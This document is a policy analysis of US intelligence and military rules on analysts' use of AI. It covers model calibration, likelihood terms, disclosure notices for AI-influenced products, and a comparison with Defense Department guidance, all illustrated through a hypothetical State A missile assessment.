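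Even a representative record does not reflect what she knows about this case. The model's draft assumed that the launchers were ready, but she has found eight reports that they are under repair. Suppose she gives the repairs an even chance of finishing in time. If they don't, the army can't move the missiles at all, so the chance of a move is roughly half of 72 percent, or 36 percent, for which the term is "unlikely". The calculation is rough, because the 72 percent already reflects some past statements that rested on a bad assumption, but it shows why she cannot rely on the corrected figure alone. "Likely" is right only if she has good grounds for thinking that the repairs will be quick.

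### How well calibrated current models are

The invented tool is a reasonably fair picture of models from 2025. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. The models' confidence in their preferred answers averaged 88 percent, and 79 percent of those answers were correct.

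Models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one set of questions, they guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a given range of the actual age. For the narrowest range, the average stated probability was 34.2 percent, while the true probability, which Michael and colleagues calculated from official life tables, was 9.6 percent. Across the whole set, the five models sold as reasoning models were close to the true probability on average, while the other six overstated it by about 14 percentage points. Forecasts about foreign armies are hard questions, so overconfidence is the relevant bias here.

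Nel reports that five models from late 2025 were wrong in 15 to 32 percent of the forecasts to which they gave more than 90 percent confidence. But other tables in the same paper show error rates above 50 percent for four of the five models in the highest confidence band, and Nel does not explain the discrepancy.

A model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random and gave each answer 25 percent would score 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, the worst scored 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than random guessing at 25 percent. One human volunteer, with internet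 access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, though a single volunteer is a weak benchmark for people in general.

The most recent evidence comes from forecasting. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, put 287 questions to eight current models as of 1 July 2026, with search tools that screened out later information. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but Astra's probabilities differed from the actual rates by about 6 points on average, and those of Opus 5.5 by about 11. An element that compared the two on accuracy alone would see hardly any difference, although Astra's probabilities are much better for an analyst choosing between "likely" and "very likely".

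Most of the harm from poor calibration comes from using a tool's numbers uncorrected. Once an element has measured the error, analysts can correct for it, as with a tool that is always 18 points too high.

### When the model chooses the word

A model's draft will often use a word such as "unlikely" without a number, so the analyst must also translate the word into a probability. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4 interpreted 12 of 17 such expressions differently from people, and the medians for "likely" were 15 percentage points apart.

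Newer models are closer to human usage. Petridis and colleagues gave 11 expressions to 19 models, which ranked them in the same order as people do but assigned somewhat higher probabilities to both positive and negative terms. The models' average for "possible" was about 51 percent, compared with 37 percent for people. Readers will therefore tend to take a term to mean a lower probability than the model assigns to it. The human surveys used for comparison are decades old, and the models rated each expression on its own, not in a report.

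The researchers also tested whether models are consistent by giving a model a number, asking for a word that fits it, and then asking in a separate request what number that word means. GPT-5.5's answer differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time. Even a 4-point error can matter near the edge of a band, since a shift from 78 to 82 percent turns "likely" into "very likely".

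None of these tests used ICD 203's bands. An element could put the scale in the tool's instructions, but that would only make the word match the model's number, which may be wrong. It is safer to have the tool give a number, correct it against the record, and let the analyst pick the term after weighing the evidence.

### Forecasting against people

Perhaps analysts should defer to models' forecasts if those are now as accurate as the best people's. Models have been catching up quickly on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, which compares them with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing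 the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close around November 2026.

The gap between AI systems and superforecasters seems to have closed sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The test could not rule out equal accuracy, but this does not show that accuracy was equal. The p-value for Cassi AI was 0.41, so the data give little sign of a gap. For the others it was between 0.14 and 0.16, which leaves more room for the possibility that the superforecasters are ahead.

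The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, as it acknowledges. It plans a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the reliance on old forecasts its main objection. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far lean toward short time horizons and data series, and away from new geopolitical situations. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but both points concern the test's design and anyone can check them.

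Head-to-head contests gave a different result, at least with older bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat bots in four consecutive quarterly contests, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them.

Wang and colleagues used the prediction market Polymarket as their human benchmark. On 54 questions, with search tools, six of the eight models scored slightly above or below the market's odds. Without search, all eight did worse than the market, so their gains came from finding public information. Li and colleagues also found that models have little forecasting ability without search. Four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, while a forecaster who gave every question the overall average would have scored 0.216. Some of these models' training data ran past the start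 of the test period, which could only have improved their scores.

The State A analyst's question is about geopolitics, where search tools may help a model little. In Wang and colleagues' test, search tools raised accuracy overall but added little on geopolitical questions and sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because the coverage was largely commentary and competing predictions. On about a quarter of all questions, with or without search, the models on average did worse than someone who always answered 50 percent. The models sometimes gave a specific rumor more weight than a newer official statement, and when the public consensus was wrong, they were usually wrong too. An adversary trying to hide or fake a deployment would try to create these conditions.

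None of these tests used classified reporting, which might help a model or mislead it further. For now, the evidence is good enough for an analyst to treat a strong model's estimate as a serious second opinion, but not to let it decide the likelihood term.

### What ICD 203 leaves unanswered

Standard 2 tells analysts to note the causes of uncertainty, such as the type, currency and amount of information, knowledge gaps, and the nature of the issue. Its examples do not include model errors. The list begins with "e.g.", so analysts may add other causes, but the directive does not specify whether they should add model errors.

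The case for listing model error is strong when the model chose what the analyst would read. Reports it passed over reduce the amount of information behind the judgment, a factor already on ODNI's list. Customers cannot see this weakness in the source descriptions, because the missing reports do not appear there. The argument against listing it is that every tool makes mistakes. If every product that involved a model carried the same warning, customers would soon stop reading it, and it would not help them judge how much to discount a particular judgment.

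A reasonable rule is to list model error as a cause of uncertainty when an unchecked mistake could change the judgment or its likelihood term. Standard 2 does not require a product to mention that a model translated a minor quotation, though the sourcing rules may. In the State A case, people have read fewer than 100 of the 400 reports. The analyst's random sample could have missed another group of contrary reports, so she should list this possibility as a cause of uncertainty.

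ICD 203 also sets no minimum track record for a tool whose probabilities analysts use, and it does not assign anyone to record the tool's results. It does not address whether a good track record can raise an analyst's confidence level. The wording allows this, since confidence may rest on "the logic and evidentiary base", and a tested method could count as part of the logic. But an analyst who has not studied State A's army and writes "high confidence" because the tool is usually right is reporting someone else's test results as her own view.

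Suppose she does find a report that the depot usually returns launchers within ten days. She can then defend "likely", and the final judgment might read:

> State A is likely to move missiles to the border within 30 days. We have low confidence in this judgment because only one report supports our assumption that the launcher repairs will take less than two weeks. We used a model to select and summarize 400 reports and have read fewer than 100 of them ourselves, so we may have missed evidence against a move.

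## Telling readers that AI contributed to a product

In her final judgment on State A, the analyst tells the customer that a model selected and summarized 400 reports, because she needed that fact to explain her low confidence. The 2020 ethics principles, ICD 505, and the framework that accompanied NSM-25 in October 2024 each contain a separate rule that requires or encourages telling readers about the use of AI, whether or not it made the judgment less certain.

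### The wording of the three rules

| | 2020 principle | ICD 505, section D.6.b | 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns about the AI | "the public and our customers" | "Recipients of IC data" | "the reader" of a report or analysis |
| What triggers the rule | The IC's AI "methods, applications, and uses" | Data "produced or substantially influenced by IC AI" | Reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" |
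| What the IC owes them | "appropriate transparency" | Notice, "such as through a watermark" | "sufficient warnings" |
| Limits | Security, technology, and what law and policy allow the IC to release | Operational, security, or sources and methods considerations that "prevent notification" | None in the text |
| Force in October 2026 | Advisory | Binding | Very probably rescinded, though ICD 505 may preserve it |

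In the principles, the U.S. Intelligence Community makes a commitment about its use of AI in general, which it could meet by publishing a description of the tools its analysts use, without labeling any individual product. The word "appropriate" leaves open how much information it must provide. Still, of the three texts, only the principles mention the public.

ODNI's rule in D.6.b of ICD 505 is firmer, since recipients "shall be informed". It is also broad, because "recipients" include analysts in other elements as well as customers, and "data" can mean a single translated intercept as well as a finished assessment. If ODNI publishes an unclassified assessment, members of the public who read it are arguably recipients too.

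ODNI's one example of a notice is a watermark, which could mean a faint mark that readers can see, as on paper, or a hidden pattern that only software can detect, as the word often means in AI. A hidden pattern would help an element trace its own documents, but it would not satisfy D.6.b by itself because readers could not see it.

D.6.b does not name the person who must give the notice. ODNI lists 21 duties for the heads of IC elements at the end of the directive, but notifying recipients is not one of them. The analyst and the software's designers may each assume that the other is providing the notice.

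The exceptions in D.6.b apply only when the considerations "prevent" notification, not when they make it inconvenient. If it would be dangerous to name the model but safe to mention that AI helped, the exception covers only the name. However, ODNI does not require anyone to record a decision to withhold notice, so a customer who sees no notice cannot tell whether the analyst worked without AI, forgot to mention it or relied on an exception. By contrast, an element that waives one of the minimum practices for managing AI risk must report the waiver to the IC's chief AI officer within three days.

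The third rule, from the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" produce and disseminate reports or analysis based solely on AI outputs "without sufficient warnings". An agency could still circulate a report written entirely by AI if it gave readers sufficient warning. An agency that left off the warning by accident may not have broken the rule, because the wording refers to intent.

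The same framework presumed that using AI as the "sole means" of producing finished intelligence analysis was high-impact. For high-impact uses, it also required an assessment of risks and benefits, realistic testing, operator training, measures against automation bias and clear human accountability. Chief AI officers could waive those duties for up to a year at a time, but they could not waive the warning because the waiver clause did not cover prohibited uses.

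"Solely" is hard to apply. A model that writes about State A works from reports that people and sensors supplied, so if that raw material counts, no analysis rests solely on AI outputs. The word makes sense only if it applies to the analytic content. Even then, the text does not settle how much human work is enough to remove the need for a warning. An officer might read a machine's report, change a comma and approve it, and exempting that report would defeat the warning's purpose.

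Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, so the warning rule now applies only if ICD 505's clause on risk management keeps the 2024 restrictions in effect. D.6.b applies either way. It covers nearly everything the warning rule covered and much more, because it extends to products that AI "substantially influenced", which can contain plenty of human work.

### What counts as substantial influence

ODNI does not define "substantially influenced". A workable reading is that AI substantially influenced a product if it helped determine the product's conclusions or the evidence they rest on. On that reading, common uses can be classified as follows.

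| What the AI did | Notice under D.6.b | Warning under the 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the analyst's spelling | No | No |
| Translated a line that she quotes | Yes for the line; for the whole product only if the judgment depends on it | No |
| Ranked her search results | Only if she relied on the ranking to decide what to leave unread | No |
| Summarized reports that she did not read herself | Yes | No, if she wrote the analysis |
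| Drafted the key judgment, which she then edited | Yes | No, unless her edits were cosmetic |
| Generated the whole product | Yes | Yes |

D.6.b covers data rather than products, which matters for translation. The English version of the defense minister's promise is data that AI produced, so a reader should know that a machine translated it. If the speech is background, a few words next to the quotation are enough. Classified documents already carry a marking for each paragraph, and an element could mark AI content the same way.

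Search ranking is the hardest case. If the eight depot reports rank 350th to 357th in the search results and the analyst stops at 100, the ranking has shaped her conclusion as much as a bad summary would have. But nearly all search software ranks its results, and software has already processed much intelligence before an analyst searches for it. According to The Cipher Brief, an NSA program identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. Requiring a notice on every product that cites one of those intercepts would make notices extremely common.

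The NSA could instead attach the notice to the intercept report, since the analyst who receives the report is a recipient of IC data. She would pass the notice on to the customer when her judgment depends on something being absent from the intercepts. For example, she would include it with "No intercepts mention a delay," because a machine may have set aside intercepts that mentioned one.

A model's draft of a key judgment crosses the threshold for disclosure even if the analyst checks every sentence. She need not cite the model as a source if reports she has read support the judgment. But the model still influenced which judgment she checked, and she may agree with one that she would never have written herself.

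The order of work matters too. If an analyst writes down her own judgment first and the model's criticism does not change it, the model has had little influence on her conclusion. But if the model finds a report that leads her to lower her estimate from "likely" to "roughly even chance", it has substantially influenced the product, and the customer should know, even though the change was an improvement.

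### The exclusion of free public tools

Because ICD 505 mostly excludes free public tools, an analyst who summarizes foreign newspapers with the free version of a chatbot has no duty under D.6.b to tell anyone she used it. If her element buys a subscription to the same chatbot, the directive applies and the same summary needs a notice. The exclusion for testing tools before buying them is narrower. It ends once the element uses the tool in its operations, so the directive covers a pilot project whose output goes into a product.

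Tradecraft standard 1 of ICD 203 fills part of the gap because it covers methodologies regardless of which tool the analyst used. If a free chatbot summarized 50 newspaper articles and the judgment depends on that summary, the chatbot was part of the methodology and the product should describe its use. The 2024 standard on citing open-source material supports the same conclusion.

Three things remain uncovered:

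- A chatbot may draft the wording of a judgment that the analyst then supports from articles she has read. It did not supply the evidence, so a description of her methods can leave it out.
- An element may circulate a machine translation of a foreign article by itself. That is data but hardly an analytic product, so ICD 203 does not apply to it.
- A methodology statement need not use the word AI. "We conducted an automated review of 50 articles" describes the method, but a customer could take it to mean a keyword search.

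Standard 1 also uses "should", while D.6.b uses "shall". The 2024 restrictions, if they remain in force, also cover free tools, but only for products based solely on AI outputs. An element could close the gap by adding one sentence to its own rules that applies D.6.b to any AI an analyst uses, regardless of owner or price.

### What the agencies do

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, has the best-documented disclosure practice. In June 2025, then-director Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth described a standard template that surrounds AI-generated products and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said the product inside "has not been touched by human hands", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*.

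The template also includes a matrix that shows which step a machine carried out. Whitworth distinguished exploiting an image, which means working out what it shows, from disseminating the result. A reader who sees that software identified the missile shelters may want someone to look at the image again, whereas if a person identified them and software sent out the finding, a mistake in identification is a human one. Software fills in the annotation from information about the product, so the agency does not depend on an analyst to remember it.

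Whitworth's description is not quite consistent, since a "100 percent machine-generated" product would not need a matrix showing which parts a machine generated. Perhaps NGA also uses the template for products in which a machine did only one step. Outsiders cannot check, because NGA declined to release the template or the full text of its notices.

NGA's labeling practice seems to cover less than D.6.b of ICD 505 does. Whitworth spoke of products that a machine made, but ICD 505 also requires a notice on an assessment that a person wrote around a machine's detections. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 IC members to label machine-made products routinely. If so, the other 17 had no routine label for them almost five months after ODNI issued D.6.b.

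In May 2026, NGA's new director announced a blueprint for making the agency "AI first", which will cover AI governance, operations and acquisition, according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). The blueprint would be a good place to set out how NGA marks work that people and machines do together.

The CIA has said much less publicly about marking AI contributions. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis, the agency's deputy director, discussed the planned "coworkers" on 9 April 2026 at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. He said they would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". He expects the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade.

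Using AI to draft key judgments plainly meets D.6.b's threshold. Using it to edit for clarity usually does not, but it can. If a model changes "State A is likely to move its missiles" to "State A is expected to move its missiles", it replaces a defined probability with a phrase that has no fixed meaning. A model that checks a draft against the tradecraft standards does not influence the content if it only points out a missing source descriptor. If it proposes a missing alternative and the analyst adopts it, the model has influenced what the customer reads.

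Accounts of the CIA's first AI-generated report, which Ellis disclosed in the same speech, differ on how much people were involved. Defense One reported that the agency "used AI to generate" it the previous year. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, summarizing Politico's coverage, called the CIA report fully autonomous. Semafor described it as written without human involvement and said it "may be the first" of its kind.

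If an officer reworked a machine's draft, D.6.b requires a notice. If nobody did, the 2024 framework's warning and high-impact safeguards would also apply, if they are still in force. Defense One's account does not mention a label or whether the report went to a customer. Even if the report was a trial that never left the agency, it would still have had recipients if other officers used it, and D.6.b does not distinguish between readers inside and outside an element.

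The Cipher Brief reported that, according to Ellis, analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite insights from AI. The open questions it listed include how analysts should distinguish AI-enabled synthesis from human judgment, and which standards should govern AI-generated content in finished intelligence. D.6.b gives only a partial answer, because a notice that AI substantially influenced a product does not show which sentences came from AI and which from the analyst.

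### Reasons to tell the reader

Whitworth justified the NGA label by saying that commanders, the secretary of defense and the president need to know what they are looking at so that they can "assess and possibly ask additional questions". This is the strongest argument for disclosure, because customers have no other way to tell whether an analyst spent a week on a fluent paragraph or a model produced it in seconds. A customer who knows that a model chose the evidence can ask how many reports a person read, and may decide to wait a day before moving ships.

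Notices also help when an element later discovers a fault in an AI tool. Suppose it learns in November that its summarizing tool drops reports that disagree with the majority. If its products since July record which model contributed to them and how, the element can find the affected ones and warn their readers. Without that record, it has to search through everything it published. An internal record linked to the IC's planned registry of models would be enough for this, but a bare "AI-assisted" label would not.

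Other analysts also read these products. One element might publish a model's unsupported claim that State A deploys its launchers within ten days, and a second element might cite that product. A model at a third element could then summarize both as two sources that agree. A notice of AI use on the first product would at least prompt someone to ask where the figure came from. D.6.b suits this problem because it protects recipients of data in general.

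### Objections, and the experiments on labels

When a model has chosen the evidence for a product, the customer cannot judge how good that evidence is without knowing what people did to look for evidence the model left out. Some analysts would say the tool does not matter, because the customer needs to know how good the evidence is, not which software arranged it. That is true of tools like spell-check, but not of tools that select evidence.

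A more practical worry is that labels will become routine. Once AI contributes to nearly every product, a label that discloses only that AI was used is little use to readers. Suppose an element sends out 1,000 products a month, AI contributes to 950, and in 50 of those a model selected the evidence and nobody checked what it left out. A product picked at random has a 5 percent chance of being one of the 50. If it is marked "AI-assisted", the chance is 5.3 percent, too small a change to act on. If the notice states what the model did and what people checked, the customer can identify all 50.

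Training may help customers use such notices. Section 5(c) of NSPM-11 gives the DNI and the Secretary of War until 3 October 2026 to develop an AI curriculum that teaches "relevant personnel" about the capabilities and limitations of current systems. Those personnel could include officials who read intelligence, though the memorandum leaves that decision to the people who design the course.

Disclosure could also lower trust in sound work. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments in which people judged managers, professors, analysts and others who had used AI. Participants had less trust in those who disclosed this than in those who did not, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. That is a reason for intelligence elements to disclose early, since reviews, inquiries or leaks could expose their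 use of AI.

An authorship label may change how much readers trust the author without changing how much they believe the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

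If these results carried over to intelligence, a label disclosing only that AI contributed would somewhat lower the analyst's standing without making the customer more careful. They may not carry over, because members of the public reading about policy have little at stake, while a commander may have lives at stake. In the West Point experiment, which is closer to military work, cadets responded more to how well the adviser had been tested than to whether it was an AI. This suggests that a notice describing how well the AI had been tested would be more useful.

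Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which intelligence customers read the same assessment with and without a label disclosing AI use. The nearest research is British and qualitative. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from a center at the Alan Turing Institute, examines how assessment bodies and agencies should present AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision makers. It recommends a layered approach, with language a non-specialist can follow in the product and details of the system's performance and limits for those who ask.

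If disclosing AI use reduces readers' trust, analysts have a reason to understate it. That favors NGA's method of having software generate the notice. But a drafting tool can log that it wrote a paragraph, not whether the analyst read the reports behind it, and it has no record of a chatbot she used elsewhere. The tool could fill in what it did, and the analyst could add what she checked.

The last objection is that notices reveal methods. An adversary who learned that only software examines images of a certain depot could try to fool the software, for example with decoys that a person would recognize. This danger is real for the detailed notice and for widely distributed copies, but slight for a general notice to an official already cleared to read the product. Under D.6.b, the danger in the first two cases does not justify omitting the notice in the third.

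### A notice for the State A product

The sentence already in the State A judgment meets much of D.6.b. It tells the customer that a model selected and summarized the reports, and ODNI does not prescribe a form. It omits the fact that a model also drafted the judgment. A short notice under the text could cover both:

> An AI model summarized the 400 reports behind this assessment and wrote its first draft. It also translated the minister's speech, and a linguist checked the quoted line. Analysts read fewer than 100 of the reports, including all those cited, and rewrote the key judgment.

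The first two sentences could come from the tool's log and the third from the analyst. If a customer asks, the element can supply the model's version and test results.

A version for a foreign partner might need to be vaguer, because the figure of 400 shows how much the United States collects on State A. The notice could say "AI summarized reporting and drafted part of this assessment," which reveals almost nothing. The security exception would justify dropping the figure but not the notice.

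Writing the notice is easier than keeping it attached to the judgment. A briefer may read out only the judgment's first sentence, or another analyst may paste that sentence into her own product. The Cipher Brief describes a near future in which a commander or ambassador questions an AI system directly and receives an assessment minutes before a meeting. That customer would know that a machine is answering, but would not know whether a person or another machine wrote the judgment it quotes unless the notice is stored with the judgment.

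## How concrete the intelligence rules are beside military guidance

The analyst had to devise the notice on the State A product herself, because ICD 505 requires a notice but does not prescribe its form. Other intelligence rules leave her nothing to devise. If she thinks an event has a 70 percent chance, she writes "likely" or "probable". A rule is concrete to the extent that it answers five questions:

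1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. At what threshold does the duty apply?
4. What record must they keep?
5. What follows if they fail?

A rule counts as an answer only if an outsider could use it to check compliance. ICD 505 meets this test on records because it gives elements three days to report a waiver. On thresholds, it lets personnel reject a model's findings "when appropriate", which fails the test because two careful people could disagree about when that is.

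The US military is a good comparison because it adopted AI principles in the same year as the IC and employs many intelligence analysts.

### What the Defense Department has written

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI in a February 2020 memorandum. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the first principle, personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.

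Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is much more exact than the intelligence rules. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, as well as less autonomous ones. Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the policy chief, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the research chief. Before fielding, it needs approval from the first two again and from the acquisition chief. Four groups of weapons are exempt from these approvals, including supervised defenses against incoming attacks.

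In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update of this directive by 3 September 2026. No new version had appeared in public by early December. The department cleared the 2023 edition for public release, so it would probably have published a replacement. In the newest public news on military autonomy, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for creating a new drone command. The article does not mention a new directive. Senator Ruben Gallego had worried that the revision would be rushed. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how a rapid revision would protect troops if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' judgment.

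The department's newest rules on generative AI cover software development. Its chief information officer approved them on 31 August 2026, and they took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and review it before it enters a codebase. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, and the team must record the models, versions and significant datasets it used.

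The Department of Defense's *Management and Oversight of DoD All-Source Analysis* (2016) requires analysis that combines several kinds of intelligence to be consistent with ICD 203 and with the principles in Joint Publication 2-0, the military's main doctrine on intelligence. Joint and Army planning doctrine covers staff outside intelligence. In a staff estimate, a section assesses how its own field, such as logistics or operations, affects what the commander wants to do. Planners may fill gaps with assumptions that are realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and they list these assumptions in the plan.

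### The scores

The table draws on the passages in each document that come closest to governing a judgment or the tool used to make it. Quotation marks indicate wording too open-ended to count as an answer.

| Passage | Who | What | Threshold | Record | If they fail | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 on likelihood | Analysts, under element heads | Use a term from the scale | Percentage bands | The product, and the element's evaluations | Not stated | 4 |
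| IC Principles (2020) on human judgment | The IC as a whole | "Tempering" AI with judgment | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0 |
| IC Framework (2020) on accountability | Element decides | Consider a list of questions | Element decides | Element decides | Nothing; advisory | 0 |
| ICD 505 on tools | Element heads and chief AI officers | Approve, test, audit and register AI | Element decides | Registry, audits, waiver reports | Not stated for people | 3 |
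| ICD 505 on people | All "IC personnel" | Inform recipients that AI was used | "Substantially influenced" | Not stated | Not stated | 1 |
| Defense principles (2020) on judgment | All "DoD personnel" | "Judgment and care" | "Appropriate levels" | Not stated | Not stated | 0 |
| 3000.09 on senior review | Named officials | Approve a weapon twice | New or substantially changed autonomous weapon | Written finding if a weapon is exempt | No development or fielding | 5 |
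| 3000.09 on human judgment | The military services and other developers | Allow for "appropriate" judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Not stated | Not stated | 1 |
| Software instruction on AI code | Developers and their teams | Review the code | Human approval if critical to security or safety | Models, versions, datasets | Unreviewed code stays out | 5 |
| Defense instruction on all-source analysis | Defense components | Follow ICD 203 and joint principles | "As appropriate" | Not stated | Not stated | 2 |
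| Planning doctrine on assumptions | The planning staff | Identify assumptions | "Realistic", "essential" | The plan | Not stated | 3 |

A few of these scores are generous. Directive 3000.09 gets full marks for its threshold because the threshold is clear for new weapons, once everyone agrees that the weapon is autonomous. But people disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating. The threshold is also less clear for modified weapons, which need a new review only if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. That wording is as open to interpretation as "substantially influenced" in ICD 505.

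The scores also measure only the text, and a rule can include answers to all five questions without the public knowing whether anyone has applied it. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review under the 2012 directive, and complained that it was unclear who decides whether a review is required. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment when reporters asked about reviews of particular weapons.

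### What the scores show

The scores support about half of what one might expect, which is that ICD 203 would be precise about the analytic product but not address AI, and that the military rules would be precise about weapon reviews and testing but general about staff estimates.

ICD 203 is precise, but mostly about how analysts express a judgment. An outsider can check whether a product uses the directive's likelihood scale, but it is much harder to check whether the product's argument is clear and logical, which is also one of the nine tradecraft standards.

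The military rules are precise about who reviews a weapon and when, but much less so about testing. Under Directive 3000.09, testing must be "rigorous" and "realistic" and give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. The directive sets no failure rate or number of trials, and leaves the research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Unlike ICD 505, it requires that weapons work against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. ICD 505 requires elements to test for "unexpected performance shifts" at intervals they choose. An element could do so without ever testing its summarizing tool on a set of reports that includes false ones planted by an adversary.

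The expectation is also wrong for staff estimates, because ICD 203 applies to only part of a military staff. The intelligence section is doing all-source analysis when it combines several kinds of reporting, so the directive covers it through the Defense Department's own instruction. The logistics and operations sections have no equivalent rule.

The expectation also does not account for the software instruction, a military rule that is precise about generative AI but concerns neither weapons nor judgment.

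A better explanation is that both sets of rules are specific about models and approvals but vague about human judgment. The intelligence directive, ICD 505, sets detailed duties for registering and auditing models but only a general one on people's power to reject a model's output. The military's Directive 3000.09 names the officials who approve a weapon, but its central standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the table, no passage on how to exercise judgment alongside AI answers more than one question.

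Part of the reason is that an official can stop a weapon or a piece of code. The only two passages that answer the fifth question require approvals before a weapon enters development and a review before code enters the codebase. Reviewers also approve analytic products, but ICD 203 does not make the tradecraft standards a condition of approval.

The volume of work also matters. Four senior officials can spend months on each of a handful of weapons a year, but nobody at that level could do the same for every paragraph the IC sends out. Mistakes with weapons are also harder to undo, whereas the IC can send a customer a corrected assessment the next morning, if nobody has acted on the first one.

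A reported agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi is also vague about human judgment. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed that no significant military operation should go ahead on an AI's decision alone. He did not explain whether a person would have to approve the whole operation or every strike.

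Like the IC's principles, the military's 2020 principles are mandatory for one purpose because of a binding directive. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them. Outside weapons, the military principles may be losing influence. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an order requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and reports that it implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

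### An assessment and an estimate on the same desk

The difference is easiest to see when an intelligence assessment and a military staff estimate reach the same commander. Suppose a US commander in the region receives the judgment that State A is "likely" to move missiles to the border within 30 days, and asks the logistics section whether an air defense battery could be ready in time. A logistics officer has a model summarize 200 maintenance reports and draft an estimate, which states that the battery "will be ready". The model has left out six reports that radar parts are on back order.

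In the assessment, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. In the estimate, "will be ready" has no defined probability, because planning doctrine has no fixed scale for such statements. If the officer would have said 70 percent when pressed, and the two events are unrelated, the chance that the missiles arrive and the battery is not ready is between about 17 percent (0.55 × 0.30) and 24 percent (0.80 × 0.30). A commander who takes "will" literally would put that chance at zero.

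The assessment also has endnotes, a confidence level and a notice about the model. The Defense Department's traceability principle requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, but it does not clearly require the officer to tell the commander that a model wrote the draft. ICD 505 does not apply, because it covers AI that the IC uses and the logistics section is not part of the IC.

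The intelligence rules and military guidance are much closer on responsibility. The officer, like the analyst, remains responsible for using the model, and in both cases reports were left out that the person never saw.

The gap looks odd beside the software rules. If the logistics team had used the same model to write a script that counts spare parts in a department system, the team would have had to review the script and record the model's version. Those rules do not cover the estimate, even though it could lead the military to move a battery across an ocean.

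There are fair reasons for requiring less of the estimate. The commander can question the officer in person, while most customers will never meet the analyst. The estimate covers the command's own forces, so anyone who doubts it can call the battery. The staff also updates it as the situation changes, which should catch some errors.

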